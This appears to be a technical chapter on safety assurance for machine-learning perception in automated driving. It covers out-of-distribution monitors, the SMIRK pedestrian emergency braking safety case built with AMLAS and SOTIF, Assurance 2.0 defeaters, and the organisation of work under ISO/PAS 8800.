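Every combination of network and monitor rejected at least 46 percent of the familiar images when the unfamiliar ones were other photographs. A few classes appear in both collections, which makes the monitors look somewhat worse than they are, but this overlap doesn't explain the results on noise. VGG16 was more confident about noise than about real photographs, and the AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, was only 0.055. WRN-28 with the same monitor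 separated noise from familiar images almost perfectly but did much worse on house numbers, so success on one kind of unfamiliar image did not reliably predict success on another.

The more elaborate monitors improved little on the baseline. ODIN had a slightly higher AUROC than the baseline on other photographs, but a lower one on house numbers for three of the four networks. OpenMax had a lower AUROC than the baseline on other photographs for every network. Henriksson and colleagues point out that OpenMax's inventors designed it to work at a single threshold, whereas this comparison varied the threshold.

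They also saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data and tested the monitors on each saved version. On other photographs, monitors generally worked better with more accurate networks. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10 percent on photographs and 20 percent on house numbers. This happened even with the baseline, which has no settings that could have been wrong. A team that retrains its network and gets the same accuracy therefore cannot assume that the monitor still works.

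### Results on driving data

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested a monitor on three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. This task is closer to finding pedestrians in a street than classifying a tiny picture of one object is. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a data set recorded mostly in German cities. The monitor rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance was too large. As a trial requirement, at least half of the pixels had to remain, with a risk of at most 15 percent, where risk is 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true areas.

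On new Cityscapes images, the networks met the risk limit while keeping at least 98 percent of the pixels. On images from Karlsruhe, they kept between 46 and 98 percent. On BDD100K, recorded in the United States and Israel, they could keep less than 1 percent at the same risk. The monitor was worst at separating correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones where the networks made the most errors. These figures are optimistic because the researchers fitted the range of thresholds to each image, which a car cannot do while driving. The data sets also differed in camera angles and labelling rules, so the change of country explains only part of the difference.

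Object detectors have better results for unfamiliar objects. Lee and colleagues calculate a Mahalanobis distance from the features inside each box and compare it only with the distances of familiar boxes of similar size that also touch, or don't touch, the image border. If the score S is higher for more familiar objects and there are n reference boxes, the rank is

u = (1 + number of reference scores ≤ S) / (n + 1)

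Raising an alarm at u ≤ 0.05 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent for each box size, provided the reference boxes are statistically interchangeable with boxes on the road. The giraffe's rank was 0.002. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the AUROC was 0.951 and 0.975 on two sets of unfamiliar objects.

There are three reasons for caution. The familiar and unfamiliar images come from different data sets, so a monitor can score well partly by detecting a difference in photographic style. The reference boxes come from images the detector trained on, which weakens the guarantee on false alarms. The method also checks only the boxes the detector draws, so it misses the giraffe if the detector draws no box around it. Engineers who compare such results with the 2022 experiment also need to check the definition of FPR95. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that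 in detector benchmarks it is the share of unfamiliar objects the monitor accepts when it accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for missed people, trained on images labelled by whether the detector YOLOv8 had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and accepts an image if their similarity is above 0.843. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the share of people the detector found in accepted images rose from 64.3 to 84.5 percent. The share rose because the monitor rejected images in which the detector had missed people; the detector itself found no more people than before. In images with rain, snow or fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

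Three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored an AUROC between 0.525 and 0.543 on the same ordinary photographs, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor had the advantage of learning from labelled failures. Still, the result shows that a detector often misses people in images that look familiar, which a monitor for unfamiliar inputs will not flag.

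For driving, the most relevant recent study is *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which tests a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames, and it reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. When set to catch 95 percent of the error frames, it also flagged 75.9 percent of the other frames. When set to catch half of the error frames, it flagged 23.9 percent of the others.

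The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to have a high score. A missed pedestrian may also have no bounding box, and therefore no confidence score to reject.

Monitors have become much better at recognising an unfamiliar object when the network has drawn a bounding box around it, but the main findings of 2022 still hold. A monitor's success depends on the network, the data and the kind of error, and missed objects are hard to detect.

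### How many alarms are correct

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 percent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 950 of them
- 99,000 are familiar, and the monitor flags 4,950 of them

Of the 5,900 alarms, 950 are correct, or about 16 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent. The best result on other photographs in the 2022 experiment was a false alarm rate of 46 percent, at which only one alarm in 50 would be correct.

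TRIM's task is easier in this respect, because about 15 percent of the frames contain a missed object. At the threshold that catches 95 percent of those frames, TRIM would still flag almost four out of five of all frames, and about 18 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A developer can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. This removes isolated false alarms but delays the car's reaction to real errors. It helps less when false alarms cluster, as they will if a wet road makes every frame look unusual.

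### What the car can do after an alarm

If the driver is attentive, the system can give a warning and hand over control. That takes time, and the car in the earlier example had only 1.6 seconds to react to a pedestrian. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried to predict misses in advance. One version of their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds ahead, close to its result for the current frame, but some of this performance may come from objects the detector was already missing. Frequent false warnings also lead people to ignore correct ones, a problem called alarm fatigue.

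When a monitor rejects a network's output, a driverless car can slow down, leave more distance, give more weight to its radar, ask a remote operator for help, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. Henriksson and colleagues note in the 2024 study that rejecting an output doesn't remove the risk. If the car drives on as before, a pedestrian in its path is in the same danger.

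The car can't brake hard at every alarm either. At ten images a second, the invented monitor above would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, or every 33 metres at 60 km/h. The criterion for emergency braking in the previous section permitted one false alarm in 2.3 million kilometres, because a car behind may not stop in time. Ignoring a detected pedestrian when the monitor flags the box as unreliable is also dangerous, because a false alarm can then prevent the braking that would have saved the pedestrian.

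The vehicle's reaction therefore has to match how reliable the alarm is. Easing off the accelerator is tolerable even if most alarms are false, but an emergency stop needs confirmation from another source. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane after every doubtful image may block an ambulance or become an obstacle to other traffic.

### What a monitor adds to the safety case

One way a monitor can support a SOTIF argument is to reduce the risk from errors that developers could not remove, much as a redundant sensor does. If the detector fails in one encounter out of 1,000 and the monitor gives a timely alarm for 80 percent of these failures, a failure goes unnoticed in one encounter out of 5,000. The team can claim a lower accident risk only if the car also reacts safely to the alarms. The SMIRK safety case for a pedestrian braking system includes a monitor for this purpose.

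The second is field observation, in which the manufacturer uses alarms to choose which recordings to examine for scenarios nobody had listed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that monitoring should cover shifts in the data as a whole as well as single inputs. If electric scooters become common in a city, each image may look only slightly unusual, but the average score across the fleet will rise. The paper also describes out-of-distribution detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data and the network's response time.

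Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for deciding whether a monitor is worthwhile. Safety gain is the net reduction in hazard, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is how much the monitor interferes with the system's task. Suppose a detector's errors would cause ten collisions. The monitor prevents six, but its needless braking causes two new ones, so the safety gain is four collisions and the residual hazard is six. If needless braking caused seven collisions, the safety gain would be negative, even though the monitor would still catch 60 percent of the dangerous errors.

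To measure these quantities, a team has to test the detector, the monitor and the car's reaction together. Guerin and colleagues stress that the result holds only for one network in one domain. The 2022 experiment's sensitivity to small changes supports this, so every retraining requires new evidence for the monitor too.

That evidence becomes harder to collect as the detector improves. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of misses, a team needs 59 independent misses, all of them caught, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the detector misses something in one encounter in 10,000, collecting them takes about 590,000 encounters. The team can provoke misses with staged scenes or simulated fog, but then it has to show that the monitor reacts to them as it would to natural ones.

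No such collection of misses can be complete for Area 3. A team can test its monitor on giraffes, house numbers and noise, but these only stand in for things nobody has thought of, and WRN-28 did almost perfectly on one and poorly on another. The team can therefore claim a measured detection rate in its safety case only for the kinds of error it has tested. The monitor is a reasonable precaution against unknown errors, but the team has no basis for estimating its detection rate on them, so it should not relax the validation target for the whole vehicle because a monitor is present.

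## The SMIRK safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

A developer eventually has to combine requirements, data, test results and monitors into a safety case, a single argument that the system is safe. Researchers lacked open examples for learned components, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It concerns SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. RISE (a Swedish research institute), Lund University and four companies developed SMIRK in a two-year project and released the code, images and safety case.

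### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera, and it makes each decision in four steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
2. If that time is below 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. The network is YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector with about 7.5 million parameters.
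3. If the network finds a pedestrian, a run-time monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. A few hand-written rules also reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds. It needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so the system has about 2.6 seconds, or 26 camera images, to recognise the pedestrian.

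The monitor is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for images like those it trained on. If x(i) are the n pixel values of the original and x′(i) those of the rebuilt image, the error is

e = (1/n) · Σ (x(i) − x′(i))²

SMIRK rejects an object if the autoencoder's reconstruction error, e, is above 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the error too little. They now crop the image to the detected box and stretch it to the average shape of a pedestrian. The monitor remained unreliable at close range, so they switch it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

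They also made the ODD as small as they could. It covers single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The ODD excludes people sitting or lying on the road.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument, for which the guidance provides a template in Goal Structuring Notation.

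| Stage | What the team does | What it produces besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the network and has experts review them | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
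| 4. Learning | Trains several models and selects one | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the model on data its developers have not seen | Verification results; a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests the whole | A log of expected errors; integration test results |

Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data, but only the independent testers see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want these testers to look for realistic ways the model could fail, because a data set that only represents normal driving will contain few difficult combinations of circumstances.

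AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues expect the acceptable level of risk to come from outside AMLAS, and they tell readers to combine it with standards such as the 2019 SOTIF specification.

### Joining AMLAS to SOTIF

Borg and colleagues built a prototype, then used the SOTIF process to write the system requirements. All the partner organisations took part in a workshop on hazards and risks. The resulting safety requirement for the whole system became the input to Stage 1 of AMLAS.

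From then on, the team worked through both processes repeatedly. When a test revealed a weakness, they made what SOTIF calls a functional modification, such as switching off the monitor at close range, and updated the AMLAS documents. They found the two processes compatible. They used SOTIF to consider the whole system of sensors, algorithms and brakes, and AMLAS to determine which evidence they needed for the network.

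The team also held two formal inspections, one of the requirements and one of the data specification. Reviewers read each document on their own, met two weeks later to compare findings, and then checked the corrections. After the first inspection, the team added two requirements it had overlooked. The network must detect pedestrians of any size, and it must detect them regardless of their appearance.

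### From ghost braking to the final claim

The workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

A single system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Because of the "only if" part, the learned component must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data. The team then required that, within 80 metres, the component produce false positives in at most 0.1 percent of images.

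To test this, the team needed images of objects other than pedestrians. Their data requirements limited these to types of object that could appear in the ODD. They chose a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder from the simulator's catalogue.

Cylinders appeared in 0.23 percent of the development images. Without them, the network did not learn to tell shapes from people. The developers trained the network for ten passes through the training data, then set its confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the limit on false positives in the development data.

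Without its monitor, SMIRK exceeded the false positive limit on new data. The rate was 0.42 percent in the internal test, which used cones and spheres, and 0.21 percent in the independent verification, which used cubes and pyramids. Even the lower rate was twice the limit. Borg and colleagues give this as the reason for the monitor. With the monitor on, SMIRK rejected every shape, and the rates fell to 0.012 and 0.015 percent. The remaining false positives were detections of real pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones, so braking would have been right.

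The team then tested the whole system in 13 simulated scenarios with a shape in the car's path, and in 13 variants with slightly different speeds and distances, and SMIRK did not brake in any of them. In the final argument, the monitor is the evidence that the component rejects unfamiliar input, which supports the top claim that the component meets its safety requirements within the ODD.

The chain of argument is easy to follow, but the false positive rate it relies on is a weak measure. The rate is calculated over all the test images, almost all of which show people, so it makes a very common error look rare. The sizes of the published test slices imply that only about 1,000 of the 208,884 verification images come from scenarios with a shape. The network alone produced 456 false positives in those images, and 688 in the corresponding 1,000 images of the internal test. Within 80 metres, the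 0.1 percent limit would permit 158 false positives, but only about 700 of the images come from scenarios with a shape, so a network could mistake more than a fifth of them for people and still pass.

The monitor let no shape through, which is much better than the limit required. But the 1,000 verification images come from 40 scripted crossings, 20 by a cube and 20 by a pyramid, so they are far from 1,000 independent trials.

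### The main results

For the other hazard, missed pedestrians, the team generated images of eight human figures: three women, three men, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios. It crossed the road at different speeds, angles and distances in 560 of them and moved along the road in the other 56. These and the 100 shape scenarios produced about 185 gigabytes of data.

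The team put each pedestrian figure in only one of the three data sets. This prevents near-copies of training images from leaking into the test, a concern on the Bosch list. The training data had two men and a woman, the internal test had 139,526 images with another man and woman, and the verification data had the third woman, the child and the construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification.

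The main results on the verification data were:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly detected pedestrian, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

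The first row understates how well the network did. Nearly 6,000 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect network would score only 96.3 percent. The network found 99.9 percent of the pedestrians present when run alone and 98 percent with the monitor.

SMIRK also met its limits on position error and processing time. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a permitted 50. The network took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image, and the requirement allowed 100.

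The team split the results into nine slices, including near and distant pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women and children. The network did worst on people partly outside the picture, detecting 84 percent of them, or 78 percent with the monitor. Although it had never been trained on images of children, it detected 99.4 percent of children within 80 metres. Beyond that distance, which is outside the range of the requirements, it detected 76 percent.

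SMIRK did not meet the requirement in the last row of the table as written. The specification allows the component to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences. In the test, Borg and colleagues raised this limit to 3 percent without explaining why. With the monitor on, 2.3 percent of sequences failed, and they concluded that SMIRK had met all the requirements.

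To test the whole system, the team selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle. These 25 included every pair of values at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

In the other collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² would have slowed it by 4 m/s, so the brakes can hardly have acted. Neither collision counts as a failure, because SMIRK is required only to start braking.

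### The monitor and the construction worker

The monitor solved the problem of ghost braking at the cost of more missed pedestrians. On the verification data, misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. This is still within the limit of 7 percent, but the misses are very unevenly distributed:

| Figure | Misses by the network alone, all distances | Misses with the monitor, all distances |
|---|---|---|
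| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

All of the additional misses happened within 50 metres, and more than 90 percent of them were of the construction worker. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in about 9 percent of those 29,000 images, which is above the limit.

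Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome slice, and found that SMIRK met them. They did not report the same check for the worker. The inspection led to a requirement to find pedestrians whatever their appearance, which suggests that the limits should hold for him too.

His clothing is a likely cause. The autoencoder had been trained on three people in casual or business clothes, so it may have rejected the worker as unlike its training data. In that case the autoencoder worked as intended, but SMIRK responds to unfamiliar input by not braking, which is sensible when the object is a pyramid but dangerous when it is a person. A rejected object also stays rejected whatever later images show, so one wrong decision can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

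It is unclear how often this would lead to a collision. SMIRK braked for the worker in all four system scenarios that included him, but four scenarios are too few to reveal a problem that affects perhaps one approach in ten.

The way the team divided the data contributed to this. The data requirements include images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD, and AMLAS applies such requirements to each of the three data sets, but the development data contained no children or workers. With only eight figures, the team could not both train on every type and use different figures in each data set, though a real project can photograph more people.

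### Where the thresholds come from

One of SMIRK's numbers, the 4-second limit, has a physical basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an earlier braking system and confirmed it by calculating stopping distances at different speeds.

The 93 percent figure has no such basis. It comes from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues give it as an example of a performance requirement and explain that their examples only clarify the method. Borg and colleagues write that they validated the figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. This shows that SMIRK can reach 93 percent, but not that 93 percent is safe enough. They say earlier research on monitors inspired the limits on missed pedestrians and false positives.

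None of these limits follows from an acceptance criterion for the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the system safety requirements should state how much risk is acceptable, but SMIRK's only system requirement does not. A linking argument like ISCaP would have to connect the limits to such a criterion. Without that connection, nobody can judge whether a 7 percent miss rate is safe, because that depends on whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on the same people.

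To judge the limit on false positives, the team would need to know how often the radar reports a non-human object as an obstacle. SMIRK's ODD contains no such objects, so this should never happen there. The team tested the shapes as a precaution, so the false positive rate can't be converted into false alarms per kilometre.

### What simulated images can support

The simulator let the team place a child 10 metres in front of a car without endangering anyone, and repeat each scene exactly with a different figure. The software also supplied the position of every pedestrian, so the team avoided the labeling errors that the Swedish interviewees described.

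The images are good evidence about SMIRK in its simulator. Under AMLAS, a team is asked to show that its test platform represents the system's real operating environment, which for SMIRK is the simulator itself. A car maker would have to show this with measurements. Some members of the SMIRK team had earlier run very similar test scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, which is a reason for caution.

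Borg and colleagues consider the negative examples, the parts of images that contain no pedestrian, the biggest weakness. Real roads have trees, signs, shadows, animals and bin bags, but the simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and the background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. The network therefore had little opportunity to make mistakes. The radar was also simplified, with the same signature for every person and a sphere's signature for every shape. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

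The lack of surprises also limits what SMIRK shows about SOTIF. The team tested known scenarios thoroughly by the standards of published research, but scripted scenes are a poor way to find unknown ones because someone has to think of everything in them. Borg and colleagues do not estimate how often SMIRK would meet an unknown dangerous scenario, although the SOTIF process requires such an estimate before release.

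### Widening the ODD

Even for this tiny ODD, AMLAS required 34 inputs, templates, data sets and documents. A larger ODD does not necessarily require more documents, but it does require more evidence in them. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with seven times of day and seven kinds of weather. If the SMIRK team repeated its 4,928 pedestrian scenarios for each combination, it would have 241,472 scenarios, still with one person on an otherwise empty road.

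Handling a second pedestrian would also require a design change, because SMIRK's policy of never reconsidering a rejected object depends on the scene containing only one object. In a crowd, the software would have to track each person separately and avoid confusing a rejected cone with a child walking past it.

Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the data and deployment stages to change most. The same kinds of requirements, such as limits on missed pedestrians and position errors, could plausibly apply, but their numerical values would need a new justification.

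A production team would also have to collect and label real images, measure performance on the car's own computer, and show that SMIRK works alongside other assistance systems that use the same sensors and brakes. It would need to monitor the cars after release and repeat much of the verification after each update. It would probably rewrite the software, since SMIRK is written in Python, which its developers don't consider ideal for safety-critical systems.

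Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits: the simulator, the minimal ODD, the single assistance system and the choice of language. They also insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. But they claim that their safety case is complete and gives sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its ODD. The main checks on that claim were project workshops and the journal's peer review. An independent safety assessor might have asked about the construction worker.

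The companies in the project were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. This is understandable for a research demonstrator, but a manufacturer needs named people who take responsibility for the decision to release a car.

### Adding doubts to the argument

A team that looks for evidence that its system is safe will usually find some, and Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to counter this. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, apply the framework to driving in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Wayve is a British self-driving company whose systems use a single network from camera to steering.

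In Assurance 2.0, the team records objections, called "defeaters", in the argument itself. It must either refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Confidence in the claim grows as the team eliminates reasons for doubting it, and the team aims to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

The monitor may reject people whose clothes are missing from its training data, which could be a defeater for the claim that SMIRK finds pedestrians whatever their appearance. To refute this defeater, the team would have to test the miss rate for each figure separately, and the construction worker would fail. The team could then train the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing, make SMIRK brake for anything at close range that the network classifies as a person, or exclude road works from the ODD. If it did none of these, the defeater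 would stay in the safety case as an accepted risk, where an assessor could see it.

AMLAS has something similar in its log of expected errors. SMIRK's log includes partly hidden people, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range, but not the worker. Unlike a defeater, a log entry doesn't need to be attached to the claim it weakens.

To help teams find defeaters, Chen and colleagues divide the safety case into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the time after release. In each phase they go through the development steps and ask about six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For SMIRK's data, a team might ask which clothes the figures wear under "materials", and about dividing false positives by all the images under "measurement".

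Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on the time before release and for requiring a lot of manual work. They also see problems in Assurance 2.0, including how to measure confidence, manage remaining doubts and handle defeaters in practice. They propose spreadsheet templates from which software can draw the argument, so that a team can update it more easily when the system changes.

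The scheme is meant to make safety cases complete. Its six factors make it harder to forget a whole area, such as the measuring equipment or the staff. They help less within an area, because a team can fill in every cell of the spreadsheet and still not think of a construction worker.

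## ISO/PAS 8800 and the organisation of machine-learning work

The SMIRK team organised its requirements, data and tests by following AMLAS. A car maker has to fit the same work into a process it already runs under ISO 26262, with suppliers and assessors who expect particular documents. Engineers and researchers had been proposing ways to do this for years before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, in 2024.

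### Lane detection in existing documents

Radlak and colleagues assign the work on a learned component to the work products that ISO 26262 already requires. They begin with the concept for the vehicle, because decisions there limit what the machine-learning engineers can do later. For example, running two different networks side by side may require two graphics processors, which are hard to add once other engineers have chosen the hardware.

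Their example is a Level 3 lane-keeping system for dry highways in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. These are some of the entries:

| ISO 26262 document | Entry for lane detection |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The system misreads an unfamiliar lane marking; the safety goal is to prevent lane departure |
| Technical safety concept | Two different algorithms with separate cameras find the lane, and the software votes between them |
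| System safety analysis | Both networks have a similar design and the same training data, so they may fail on the same images |
| Software safety requirements | Two people label every image, and a third labels a random 10 percent |
| Dependent failures analysis | Someone made the second set of labels by shifting the first by a constant offset |
| Software test report | The data contain no highways in winter, and the run-time monitor does not recognise winter |
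| Safety validation report | The system does not notice rain and lets the driver switch it on outside its ODD |

The copied labels show why it matters where a check is made. A test of whether the two sets agree might find only a small, steady difference and pass them, but an engineer writing the dependent failures analysis has to ask whether the two sets are independent.

The design itself is less convincing, because when two detectors disagree, voting cannot establish which one is right. The findings in the table are also invented, since nobody built the system. Radlak and colleagues left pass marks out of scope and called their mapping a preliminary proposal to be used until a dedicated standard existed.

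### Four steps from eleven companies

Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, paid more attention to the network and less to the paperwork of ISO 26262. Their white paper came from eleven companies, including BMW, Baidu, Intel and Volkswagen. An appendix divides the development of a neural network into four steps:

| Step | What the team decides or does | Documents it produces |
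|---|---|---|
| Define | The ODD, the objects to detect and the qualities to measure | Specifications for the data, labels, network and measures |
| Specify | Which data to collect, how to label them, and how to design the network and the software around it | Labelled data, a report on label quality, an architecture specification |
| Develop and evaluate | Training, testing and compressing the network | Training settings, test reports, code for run-time checks |
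| Deploy and monitor | Watching for new objects and changed conditions | Reports on performance, rare cases and distribution shift |

Some of the practical advice concerns how to define and label object classes. A team has to decide whether someone on a Segway is a person or a cyclist, because a network trained on inconsistent labels learns to give inconsistent answers. Classes that are hard to separate, such as "child" and "grown-up", reduce performance, but a single class called "dynamic object" gives the planning software too little information to react safely.

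Wood and colleagues also warn that compressing a network after training can make it considerably less robust. Developers often compress a network to fit the car's computer, by removing less important parameters or storing parameters with fewer digits. Test results from before compression may therefore not hold for the network that customers get.

Another piece of advice is to add the validation images on which the network fails, along with more like them, to the training data. The team then needs new validation images, because otherwise it would be testing the network on examples used to train it.

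One of the white paper's guiding questions is what detection rate the function requires. The paper leaves the answer to the reader and includes a disclaimer that the appendix is not a complete solution. Radlak and colleagues object that the four steps do not map to ISO 26262 and lack a precise set of work products.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. Like the 2019 SOTIF specification, it is a Publicly Available Specification. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

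ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle, which avoids some of the duplication that Radlak and colleagues had feared from a separate standard. The team follows the adapted parts of ISO 26262 for faults and the extended concepts of ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not perceive the road. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to that unit. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. This system involves no complex sensors, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough.

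ISO again left much open, but the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains why, whereas in 2019 readers had to infer the reasons. AI has too many applications in vehicles, and the state of the art changes too quickly, for ISO to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. ISO therefore concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, the structured reasoning at the centre of a safety case.

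### The life cycle of a pedestrian detector

Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts after the hazard analysis. Under the older standards, the vehicle team has already found that a missed pedestrian can be fatal and has given the AI system a safety requirement. "AI system" here means the trained model and the software that prepares its input and processes its output.

The AI team turns this requirement into more precise ones. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the team also uses a description of the possible inputs, desired properties such as robustness, the results of safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered on the road. If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, the vehicle team may have to change the requirement, for instance by adding a radar or lowering the top speed at which the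 braking function operates.

In ISO/PAS 8800, data have their own life cycle, in which the team analyses how the data set could make the detector unsafe, writes requirements for the data set, designs and builds it, verifies and validates it, and maintains it. According to the table of contents, the clause on data takes up about 16 pages, whereas the annex on off-line training in the 2019 SOTIF specification had two.

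Abbaspour and colleagues stress that the team must link each AI safety requirement to its data requirements, in both directions. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1 percent of pedestrians on lit streets at night, and the test set contains 120 such pedestrians. Even if the detector finds all of them, the evidence is weak, because a detector that misses exactly 1 percent would do so 30 percent of the time:

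0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

An engineer who follows the link from the requirement to the data has a chance to notice this before the test.

The team next tests the model, then the AI system, and checks that the AI system's requirements achieve their purpose in the larger system. Safety analysis runs alongside and may lead to new requirements or new data. After release, the manufacturer collects field data, assesses the risk and takes countermeasures. It must approve a modified AI system again before putting it back into operation.

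*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the assurance argument as an activity that spans the system's whole life, and ISO includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release. Such a rule could help the teams that Saeeda and Abraham interviewed, since their evidence lost value with every new version, but it doesn't give them more time to do the re-evaluation.

### Activities, methods and pass marks

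Critics of the 2019 specification complained that ISO told them what to achieve and not how. For ISO/PAS 8800, it helps to separate three things that a standard can provide. A required activity is work the team must do, a method is a way of doing it, and a pass mark is the result that counts as good enough. For a pedestrian detector, they are distributed roughly like this:

| Decision | Activity | Method | Pass mark |
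|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector must achieve | Derive AI safety requirements | ISO provides a workflow, with more detail for supervised learning | The team sets the permitted miss rate |
| What the detector will encounter | Define the input space | The team decides what counts as a pedestrian | The team decides when the definition is complete enough |
| Which images to collect | Analyse, specify and check the data set | ISO provides a data life cycle | The team decides how many night-time pedestrians are enough |
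| How to find weaknesses | Analyse the safety of the AI system | The team chooses a technique, such as fault trees or FMEA | The team decides when to stop looking |
| Whether to add a monitor | Select protective measures | ISO gives examples in an annex | The team sets the alarm threshold |
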